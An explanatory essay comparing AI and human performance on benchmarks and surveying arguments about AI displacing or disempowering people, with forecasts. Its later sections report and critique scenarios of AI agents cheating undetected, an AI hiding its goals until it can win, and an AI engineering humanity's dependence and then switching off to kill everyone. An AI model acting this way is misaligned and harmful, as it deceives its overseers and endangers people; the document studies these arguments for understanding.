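When the full test came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model keeps. It scored 99.9% with a second harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an age of artificial general intelligence based on the higher score.

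The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. On the standard one, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The other keeps Astra's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. The lower score, from the standard harness, is fairer for comparing models, since every developer's model gets the same harness. The higher score may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, who can remember what they were just thinking without notes.

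ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the better memory, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

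People's advantage had also been smaller than the slogan "humans can solve 100%" suggests. The foundation gave each game to ten members of the public and kept it if at least two of them finished it. An average person might fail many of these games, and the baseline for each level includes only people who completed it.

None of this settles whether Astra was faster than people. People who finished a game took a median of 8.1 minutes. If a game needs 300 actions, that is about 1.6 seconds per action, in which a model generating 100 tokens a second could write only 160 tokens. If the model needed half as many actions, it could write 320 tokens for each and still match the human time. ARC Prize says Astra finished 3.66 times faster with the better memory than without it, but gives no time in minutes to compare with the human median.

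It does give costs. A run through the 55 games on that harness cost between $17,000 and $24,000, or at least $315 a game, while a person cost about $13 per attempt plus $5 for a win. Cost is a poor guide to time, because a company can finish sooner by paying for more or faster chips. Still, these costs show that Astra used a great deal of computation to keep its number of actions low.

More reasoning made the games cheaper, however. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% for about $50,000 with reasoning switched off and 62.7% for $26,000 with reasoning at the maximum, though a little reasoning gave a worse score than none. Maximum reasoning probably cost less because Astra wasted fewer moves, so the number of tokens a model writes before each move is a poor guide to how long it takes to finish a task.

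### FrontierMath Tier 4

AI models have a clearer lead in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems from the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, and Epoch's figure is 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

A mathematician may need days or weeks to solve a problem like these, even in her own field. The most direct timed comparison used easier ones. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and students four and a half hours to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. The teams solved 19% on average, while OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Counting every problem that at least one team solved, the teams together solved about 35%, so the people as a group knew more than the model. Most teams would probably have done better with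 a week. But o4-mini was a small, cheap model even then, and on problems of this kind people no longer have an obvious advantage in speed or quality.

FrontierMath's problems do suit machines. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check, which Epoch needs in order to mark thousands of attempts. Mathematicians also choose which problems are worth solving, and FrontierMath doesn't test that.

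### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon looks like a measure of speed, since METR states it in hours, but it measures difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR works it out as follows:

1. People with relevant experience do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR times them.
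2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to its success rate. If a task takes people a time *t*, the model's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ), where *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half, so *H* is the model's time horizon.

If a model has a horizon of 12 hours and *b* is 1, it would complete 75% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour tasks. At a success rate of 80%, its horizon would be three hours. These hours measure how long the tasks take a person. The model itself might need twenty minutes or two days for the 12-hour task. On chips twice as fast, it would finish in half the time, but its horizon would stay the same.

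*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the length of tasks that AI models can handle, measured by how long people would need for them. It gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the second number literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few long tasks and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

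Horizons are also hard to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks taking two minutes. Increasing a horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than increasing it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

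The people METR timed were usually skilled but new to the particular code. In one small comparison in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, they took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the programmers who maintained the software. On that basis, a 16-hour horizon might correspond to between one and three hours of work by somebody who knows the code.

This may explain a dispute about how useful the measure is. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. He blames the tests, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, says that its agents completed only 46% of tasks that would take people two to four hours, which implies a horizon of perhaps three hours or less.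 Naam is probably right that real work is messier than a test. But if OpenAI's time estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, the difference between outsiders and insiders could also account for much of the gap.

METR extended its test on 20 November 2026 to include much longer tasks than before and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

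### When the world doesn't wait

Nearly all these tests carry no penalty for slowness, but a driver or goalkeeper who took eight minutes to think would fail. Swift, the racing drone from Zurich, could react quickly only on a course it had practised, while reasoning models can handle unfamiliar problems but usually need time.

*VideoGameBench* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, tested general-purpose models on popular video games from the 1990s. The models saw the screen and had to press the buttons, and the game kept running while they decided what to do. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got through 0.48% of the games' content. On a smaller set of games that paused while the model was thinking, the best score was 1.6%. So slowness hurt the models, but it can't have been their main problem. They also lost track of where they were and misread what was on the screen.

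In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of time pressure using simple games, such as one in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. The game advanced one step each time the model had written a certain number of tokens. An agent that reasoned briefly before each move kept up with the traffic but planned badly. One that reasoned at length made better plans, but like Boyd's slower pilot, it acted after the situation had changed.

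Wen and colleagues got the best results by running two processes side by side, one that kept planning and another that made each move before time ran out, using whatever the planner had worked out so far. As the games got harder and the time shorter, this combination did better than either process alone.

Robot makers use the same arrangement, because a robot has to correct its movements many times a second to avoid dropping things. Helix, which the American company Figure announced in February 2025 for its humanoid robots, has two parts:

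- The planner is a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers. It looks at the scene, interprets spoken instructions and updates its intentions seven to nine times a second.
- The reflex layer is about a ninetieth of that size. It turns the latest intention into movements of the arms, hands and body 200 times a second.

The reflex layer therefore makes between 22 and 29 corrections for every update from the planner. If a cup starts to slip, this layer can tighten the grip before the planner has processed the picture. Nvidia's GR00T N1, announced a month later, has a similar design, with a planner that runs ten times a second and a movement layer that runs 120 times a second. These figures come from the companies and measure how often each layer runs, not how well the robots do the work.

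People work in much the same way. Someone who touches a hot pan pulls her hand back before she feels the pain, then decides whether to run it under the tap.

Google DeepMind built a table-tennis robot with a set of fast controllers, each trained for one kind of stroke, and a slower controller that chose which to use and adapted to the opponent. In 2024 it played 29 matches against people it had not played before. It won 13, beating every beginner and just over half of the intermediate players, but lost to every advanced player. A ball at ten metres a second crosses the table in about 0.27 seconds. A language model at 100 tokens a second could write about twenty words in that time, so it could not have played by reasoning about each ball in words.

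Those results are two years old, and a better robot may beat the advanced players. But the arrangement has a more general weakness, which is that a fast layer can only do what its training prepared it for, and anything else has to wait for the planner. If a mattress falls off the lorry in front, a car whose reflex layer has learned to brake for obstacles will brake. But if there is a motorcyclist alongside and another lorry close behind, deciding whether to swerve instead means taking in the whole scene in about a second. People often get this wrong too. Still, the claim that people think faster is most plausible in situations that are both new and urgent. These are also the hardest situations to test, because they stop being new once developers can practise on them.

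### Where people still lead

By late 2026 the best-documented human lead is in research without a clear goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two not-yet-published research papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A later run on one of the papers with a newer OpenAI model had much the same result.

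Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge work harshly when it differs from their own. But METR's November update points in the same direction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely on problems where a computer can check the answer, and no existing program checks whether an idea for an experiment is good.

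OpenAI's figures, which nobody outside the company has verified, show that the agents do some parts of its research much better than others. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but 35% at launching it and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that they finished without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looked finished could contain serious mistakes.

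The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the kinds of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. The staff OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said an AI system had helped with some of the main ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

A low success rate can cancel out a large advantage in speed. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours. An agent finishes it in half an hour, she spends an hour checking the result, and if it is wrong she starts again from nothing. With a success rate of 35%, the average time to a correct result is

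0.5 + 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 5.4 hours,

only 10% less than if she had done it herself. For a three-hour task at 46%, the same sum gives 3.1 hours, so she would have been slightly quicker alone. Making the agent ten times faster would save her just 27 minutes in either case. Raising its success rate to 79% would bring the three-hour task down to about 2.1 hours.

The half hour and the hour are invented, and the example understates how useful the agents are. A failed attempt often contains something useful, and a person can sometimes rescue it with brief advice. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The researcher can also do something else while the agent works, or run several agents at once. The Rundown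 AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running together at their busiest moment on an average day. Running more agents helps only to the extent that researchers have time to check the results.

Checking results can take a long time even in mathematics, where right and wrong are clear. OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and it made more corrections later in the month. The error rate may be no worse than that of human mathematicians, who seldom publish so many results at once. But someone has to find the errors, and machines that write faster produce more work to check.

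People also have an advantage in knowing what someone wants, which directly affects speed. Mowshowitz, who follows each new model closely, writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has just as much trouble working out what the user asked for. This is one commentator's impression, based on his own use and other people's complaints. A colleague who writes slowly but understands the request the first time can finish before a model that has to do the job three times.

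## How machines that outperform people could displace them: arguments since 2000

If machines overtook people at everything, including research judgement and understanding what somebody wants, where people still lead, that alone would harm nobody. Kasparov went on earning a good living after Deep Blue beat him at chess. People become obsolete only if they lose their work, their power or their lives because machines outperform them. Since 2000, writers have proposed several ways this could happen, and each depends on at least one doubtful step.

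### Joy's warning

In the autumn of 1998, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was in a hotel bar with Searle when Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy (2000) recalls in *Why the future doesn't need us* that he had always thought of such robots as science fiction, and was taken aback to hear somebody he respected call them a near-term possibility.

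Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage that Joy found disturbing and partly convincing. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and reasoned like this:

1. Machines' decisions bring better results, so people let machines make more of them.
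2. The whole system becomes too complicated for people to run.
3. People then depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide".
4. So the machines are in control, although nobody gave them power and they didn't seize it.

The last step, that people would lose control, doesn't follow from the others. Airline passengers can't dismiss the pilot mid-flight, but he still takes them to the city on their tickets. People would lose control only if they also could no longer tell the machines what to aim for, and the passage contains little explanation of why that would happen.

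In Kaczynski's alternative, a small elite would control the machines and no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, while a kind one might keep them much as people keep pets. This could happen even if the machines always obeyed, but the elite would have to gain sole control of them while everyone else still had jobs and votes.

Joy was most afraid of technologies that can copy themselves, because one robot, unlike a bomb, could become many. He expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and thought a robot species would be only a small step further. He also quoted Moravec, who compared robots with the mammals that crossed from North to South America when the continents joined and wiped out almost all the marsupials there. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter,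 energy and space until people couldn't afford to live.

Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work, as the United States had given up biological weapons. That precedent is less encouraging than he thought, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, replied that futurists count "1, 2, 3" and then jump to a million. In the 1950s, enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators and worried neighbours slowed the industry to a crawl. This is a good objection to Joy's "small step" from a robot to a robot species, though protesters and regulators can slow a technology only while they have some power. Brown and Duguid also wrote that robots couldn't learn in any significant way, a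 reassurance that has aged badly.

### Hendrycks: competition selects for selfish systems

Butler thought that people's choices between machines worked like natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explains why those choices might produce machines that harm people. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

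1. AI agents will differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt what works.
3. Some kinds will spread faster than others.
4. The kinds that spread fastest will tend to be selfish.
5. So selfish agents will come to dominate, and people will lose control of them.

"Selfish" here means only that a system behaves in ways that spread it at others' expense, with or without malice. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a cow will eat it. An AI agent told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes make its owner more money, and other firms will then copy it.

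Suppose 1% of agents cut corners, and in each generation they leave 10% more successors than the honest ones. They would make up half of all agents after about 48 generations. That would take 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years, but only four years if firms replaced their agents every month. Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI might eventually pass within minutes.

If fines and lost customers instead made the corner-cutters multiply by 10% less in each generation, fewer than one agent in 10,000 would cut corners after the same 48 generations. Step 4 therefore depends on who does the choosing and what they can see. Dog breeders produced obedient dogs by choosing the obedient ones. Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, the web browser, also counts against his argument. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to remove, but it was slow and insecure, so people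 still switched to Chrome.

Hendrycks replies that selection also favours systems that only appear useful. An agent that cheats on a firm's tax return and doesn't get caught looks the same as one that is very good at tax. He also expects firms to stop checking after months without an error. His argument is therefore most convincing where the buyer can't check the work, or where somebody else suffers the harm, as with pollution. It is much less convincing for a product like a browser, whose users notice its faults every day.

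### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power even if every AI system did what its owner asked:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and spending, and partly because they can't run without people's work.
2. Competition replaces that work with AI.
3. Institutions then have less reason to look after people, and people have less money and influence with which to steer them.
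4. Each loss makes the others worse. A firm that profits from replacing its staff, for example, can spend some of the profit on lobbying against laws that would protect them.
5. In the end people can't command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century. They would be disempowered in the relative sense if the economy grew tenfold and their share fell to 6%. They would earn as much as before, but their share of spending would fall to a tenth of what it was, so firms would have much less reason to make what workers wanted. Absolute disempowerment would be worse, since people would struggle to buy necessities even in a rich economy.

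Human soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order robots would have carried out, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Ideologies have also needed living people to spread them, but AI systems could go on spreading one even after it had killed all its followers.

The argument assumes that institutions would stop looking after people they no longer need, which is doubtful. Kulveit and colleagues' evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil money instead of taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. But in the Gulf states, migrants do most of the work and have few rights, while citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less, get free health care and often a government job. If treatment depended on economic usefulness, the migrants would be treated better than the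 citizens. Rulers do, however, need their citizens not to rebel, which suggests that people would lose more from the automation of the police and the army than from the automation of offices.

Norway is a more hopeful case. It found oil in 1969 and has remained a democracy, probably because it already was one. It doesn't fully test the argument, since the country still needs Norwegians to work and pay tax.

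*Why do we need social singularity?* finds another weakness in such scenarios, which assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. AI companies need paying customers, reliable electricity and chips from factories on the other side of the world. Mass unemployment or riots could interrupt all of these, slowing the process long before people had lost all their power.

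### Comparative advantage

Economists have an objection to the idea that people's work will become worthless. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as David Ricardo showed for countries in 1817. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person and an AI both make hamburgers and cat videos, at these costs in joules of energy:

| | One hamburger | One cat video |
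|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI | 5 | 20 |

The AI is far better than the person at making both videos and hamburgers. But suppose she makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. She has used 10,000 joules to get two hamburgers that would have taken her 20,000 to make. The AI has used 10 joules to get a video that would have taken it 20. Both are better off, as they would be at any price between one and four hamburgers per video.

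The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok uses this reasoning in *AGI will not make labor worthless*. He adds that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI systems, and that the systems' owners will spend some of their gains on things other people make.

The example also shows that the trade is worth little to her. Even at the best rate, she gets four hamburgers for 10,000 joules, which is enough energy for the AI to make 2,000.

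Wages would have a similar ceiling. If an AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for 50 cents, no firm will pay a person more than 50 cents for that hour. Comparative advantage still holds, so the trade benefits both sides and the bookkeeper can have as much work as she likes. But 2,000 hours a year would earn her $1,000, less than a month's rent in many American cities. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues more generally that the market price of labour need not be enough to live on. Tabarrok agrees that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work but doesn't guarantee that they will earn enough to eat.

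Horses are the usual example of why comparative advantage may not protect workers from machines. They must have had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Tabarrok (2025) takes up this objection in *What About The Horses?* but still expects people to do better than horses did.

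He could be right for some time, because the machine costs 50 cents only if there are enough machines. If chips were scarce, and a drug company would pay $40 an hour for the ones that could do the bookkeeping, no firm could rent them for 50 cents. The bookkeeper could then keep a decent wage, but only until manufacturers had made enough chips. People may also keep paying for some work because a person does it, as they pay for live music when a recording is cheaper. And if machines made food and clothes very cheaply, $1,000 would buy more than it does now. It might not buy more housing or heating, since data centres need land and energy too. Moravec worried that robot industries would bid up prices in this way.

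### Ownership, law and votes

People can live on what they own as well as on wages, and in an economy where machines do nearly everything better, their property matters far more than their skills. If the woman who makes cat videos owned her 10,000 joules as fuel, the AI could afford to pay her nearly 2,000 hamburgers for it, instead of four for her work.

Most people own very little that would be of value to a machine. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine tenths of the shares that households own, and the poorer half hold almost none. Governments would have to provide what people lack. Moravec thought taxes on robot industries could support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also assigns much of the remedy to governments. In its account no single system causes the harm,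 so they have to manage how AI enters the economy and make sure that people's needs are met.

Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem without solving it. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and fairly content. If it is instead funded by AI profits and pays them an allowance, it can control them by threatening to stop the payments. They could vote it out if it still held elections and obeyed the result.

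Property has the same weakness. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that trade benefits both sides only if neither can take the other's property or force the other to work. Europeans who reached America could have grown richer by trading peacefully with the people who lived there, but they often took the land instead because it could be worth more to them than its owners' labour.

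The protections can still help. Rich countries already support millions of pensioners whose work nobody needs. But pensioners won their pensions as workers and voters, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. People will find it much easier to get a share of the machines' profits while employers and armies still need human workers and soldiers.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: the case for extinction

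A machine that could simply take what it wanted would have no need to trade. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue that people should expect this from any superintelligence built with methods like today's:

1. Developers don't write an AI model line by line. They grow it by training, without fully understanding the result, so they can't choose exactly what it will want.
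2. A sufficiently clever model will have goals of its own, and these will conflict with people's.
3. It would win the conflict as easily as chess programs beat the best players.
4. Its plans for the world would leave no room for people, so everyone would die.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the book's "default outcome", the one that happens unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane call the case speculative, partly because no existing system could improve itself on its own. That objection has weakened since 2025 because AI agents now do part of the research behind their successors, although people still direct them.

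A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the central thesis unproven. It says the case depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Chess is an imperfect comparison because both players start with equal armies. A good club player could beat the world's best program if the program began with only its king and pawns. An AI in a data centre whose owners control the electricity starts with very little power. It might persuade or trick people into giving it more, but even if it doesn't, competition may lead firms and armies to hand over factories, bank accounts and weapons. Such gradual disempowerment would make the later steps of this argument more likely.

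The most doubtful part of the theory is its account of what happens before the first superhuman system. If AI systems improve gradually, some will probably pursue the wrong goals while they are still too weak to do much damage, and developers can learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a clever system would wait until it could win, so developers would have only one chance to get the first really dangerous one right. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because good behaviour fits it as well as bad behaviour does. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a reply by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The theory can still be partly tested. Whenever a weak system clumsily tries to get round its owners, that is some evidence that models pick up goals nobody intended, and some evidence that they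 don't wait.

### Stock: people as useful servants

In the book extract *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) argues that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people. He says they already work late to build its data centres, mine its rare earths and expand its power supply, and believe they do so on their own initiative. He adds that AI would have no reason to compete with people for a wet planet, since it works best in a cold vacuum.

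The point about vacuum is doubtful. A vacuum insulates, as in a thermos flask, so chips in space can lose heat only by radiating it away.

As Butler saw in 1863, machines need people only until they can manage without them, and this limits the argument from usefulness. Stock gives an example himself when he describes how an AI could get rid of humanity if it wanted to. It would wait a hundred years while people put it in charge of transport, commerce and farming, and built robots to do everything that people now do. Then, when people had forgotten how to live without it, it would switch itself off everywhere at once. But once those robots existed, the AI would no longer need human miners, and that need was Stock's main reason for it to keep people.

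The plan would also spare anyone who had never relied on the AI, so to kill everyone, the AI would have to do more than switch itself off.

Stock's other reason for optimism is that people need very little compared with the resources available in space. Yudkowsky has replied that a billionaire won't necessarily give a stranger $77 just because he can easily spare it. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is roughly the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of a $170 billion fortune. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's further point that people might not be able to produce as much with that sunlight as a superintelligence could.

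That answer would be enough if an AI cared only about its own projects. But the less an AI has to give up to spare people, the less it would have to care about them to do so. So it matters a great deal whether training on human writing and human approval leaves a model with a little concern for people or none.

### Evidence from jobs and surveys

The best evidence that AI is displacing anyone concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined payroll records for millions of Americans. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs between late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and July 2025. This estimate allows for how each employer was doing. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

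AI may not explain all of this. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab found no unusual disruption in the American job market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the fall would be evidence that competition replaces people's work, not that people later lose power. The pattern does resemble Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that firms and individuals will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. A firm that hires no junior programmers now will have few experienced ones in ten years, and may then have to rely on AI even for work that people would have done better.

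The evidence about extinction is mostly opinion. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite Grace and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, 37.8% to 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI would have consequences as bad as human extinction, but the median answer was only 5% or 10%. Some versions of the question counted permanent disempowerment along with extinction. About 15% of the researchers who received the survey answered it.

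They also contradicted themselves about dates. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same thing. These answers suggest that their percentages for extinction are rough guesses, even though people who build AI know a lot about how it works. The percentages still show that the worry isn't confined to a few eccentrics.

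Koçak and colleagues studied disagreements about AI in podcast interviews, covering jobs as well as extinction, and found that optimists and pessimists rarely disagree about current facts. When the researchers paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions, 82% of the pairs about existential risk contradicted each other, but only 37% of the pairs about jobs did. For instance, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without government help.

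Nearly half of the basic disagreements about jobs were over forecasts. Optimists expect machines to take routine tasks and people to move on to better ones, as in the past. Some pessimists think this time is different, because AI can do the thinking that people used to move on to. Both sides expect some jobs to go at first, so payroll figures from the first few years won't settle this. Better evidence would be whether the young people who can't get a first programming job find equally good work elsewhere.

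### Faster machines and cheaper machines

Machines could displace people in most of these ways without thinking faster than they do. Suppose a surveyor values a house in a day and charges $200, while a machine takes three days and costs $5 a day. The machine's valuation costs $15, and a lender that runs three machines still gets one valuation a day. Only customers who can't wait three days will pay the surveyor.

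| Route | What the machines must be | Would people be safe if they stayed faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence (Joy) | Better at making decisions | Only where decisions can't wait |
| Selection (Hendrycks) | Easy to copy and replace | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Cheaper for the same work | Only in urgent jobs |
| Extinction (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Able to win a conflict | Perhaps, if they noticed in time |
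| Being switched off (Stock) | Indispensable and patient | No |

Speed matters most in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The faster a machine thinks, the harder it is for people to meet Wiener's condition and stop it in time. But a slow machine could also win if nobody noticed what it was doing for years, or if there were millions of copies of it. Among the pessimistic arguments about existential risk that Koçak and colleagues collected, 11 relied on technology outpacing human oversight and 14 on a superintelligence whose goals have no place for people. A lasting human lead in speed would be a good answer to the arguments about oversight, but not to those about a superintelligence's goals.

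## Whether the human lead will shrink: forecasts for 2027 and after

People still do better than AI models at open-ended research and at working out what someone wants. Many forecasters start from METR's chart of time horizons when they estimate how long this lead will last. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate.

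### Extrapolating the time horizon

The chart plots each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. To extend the line, a forecaster counts how many doublings separate the latest horizon from a target. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, so the distance is

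log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

If the doubling time is four months, this would take 14 months, until July 2027; if it is seven months, it would take 24 months, until May 2028. A working year of 2,000 hours is about seven doublings away, so it would be reached in September 2028 with the shorter doubling time or June 2030 with the longer one.

The estimated rate of progress depends on which years are included. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Poleg's chart of METR's results up to April 2026 gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

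The starting time horizon is less certain than its doubling time. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a month. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error that size shifts the forecast date by about five months.

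Horizons measured at a 50% success rate also overstate how useful the models are, since work such as bookkeeping requires much higher reliability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's horizon at about four hours for an 80% success rate. A horizon of one working month is then 5.4 doublings away, which would take 22 to 38 months instead of the 14 to 24 months implied by the 50% horizon. But people fail at tasks too, and METR averages only the times of their successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

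METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's chance of success varies among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes it more useful than a model with an even chance on every task, provided the user can tell beforehand which kind of task she has.

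A model with a one-month horizon might not be able to do a month of someone's job. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Agents also did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people who share the chart often take it to mean that models will soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

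METR found that steady doubling fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight-line increase did. But growth that eventually levels off looks much like steady doubling in its early stages, and until it starts to slow, nobody can tell from the results how high it will go.

### Forecasts and their definitions

Published forecasts for human-level AI differ by almost ninety years, partly because they are about different things.

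| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project (April 2025) | AI does all the coding that an AI company's best engineer can do, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website: "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One program holds a convincing conversation, does well in a school mathematics exam and learns an old video game, among other tests | August 2028 |
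| Metaculus: "first general AI system" (July 2026) | It passes for human in a two-hour conversation with sceptical judges, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers (2023) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (spring 2026) | AI outdoes a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

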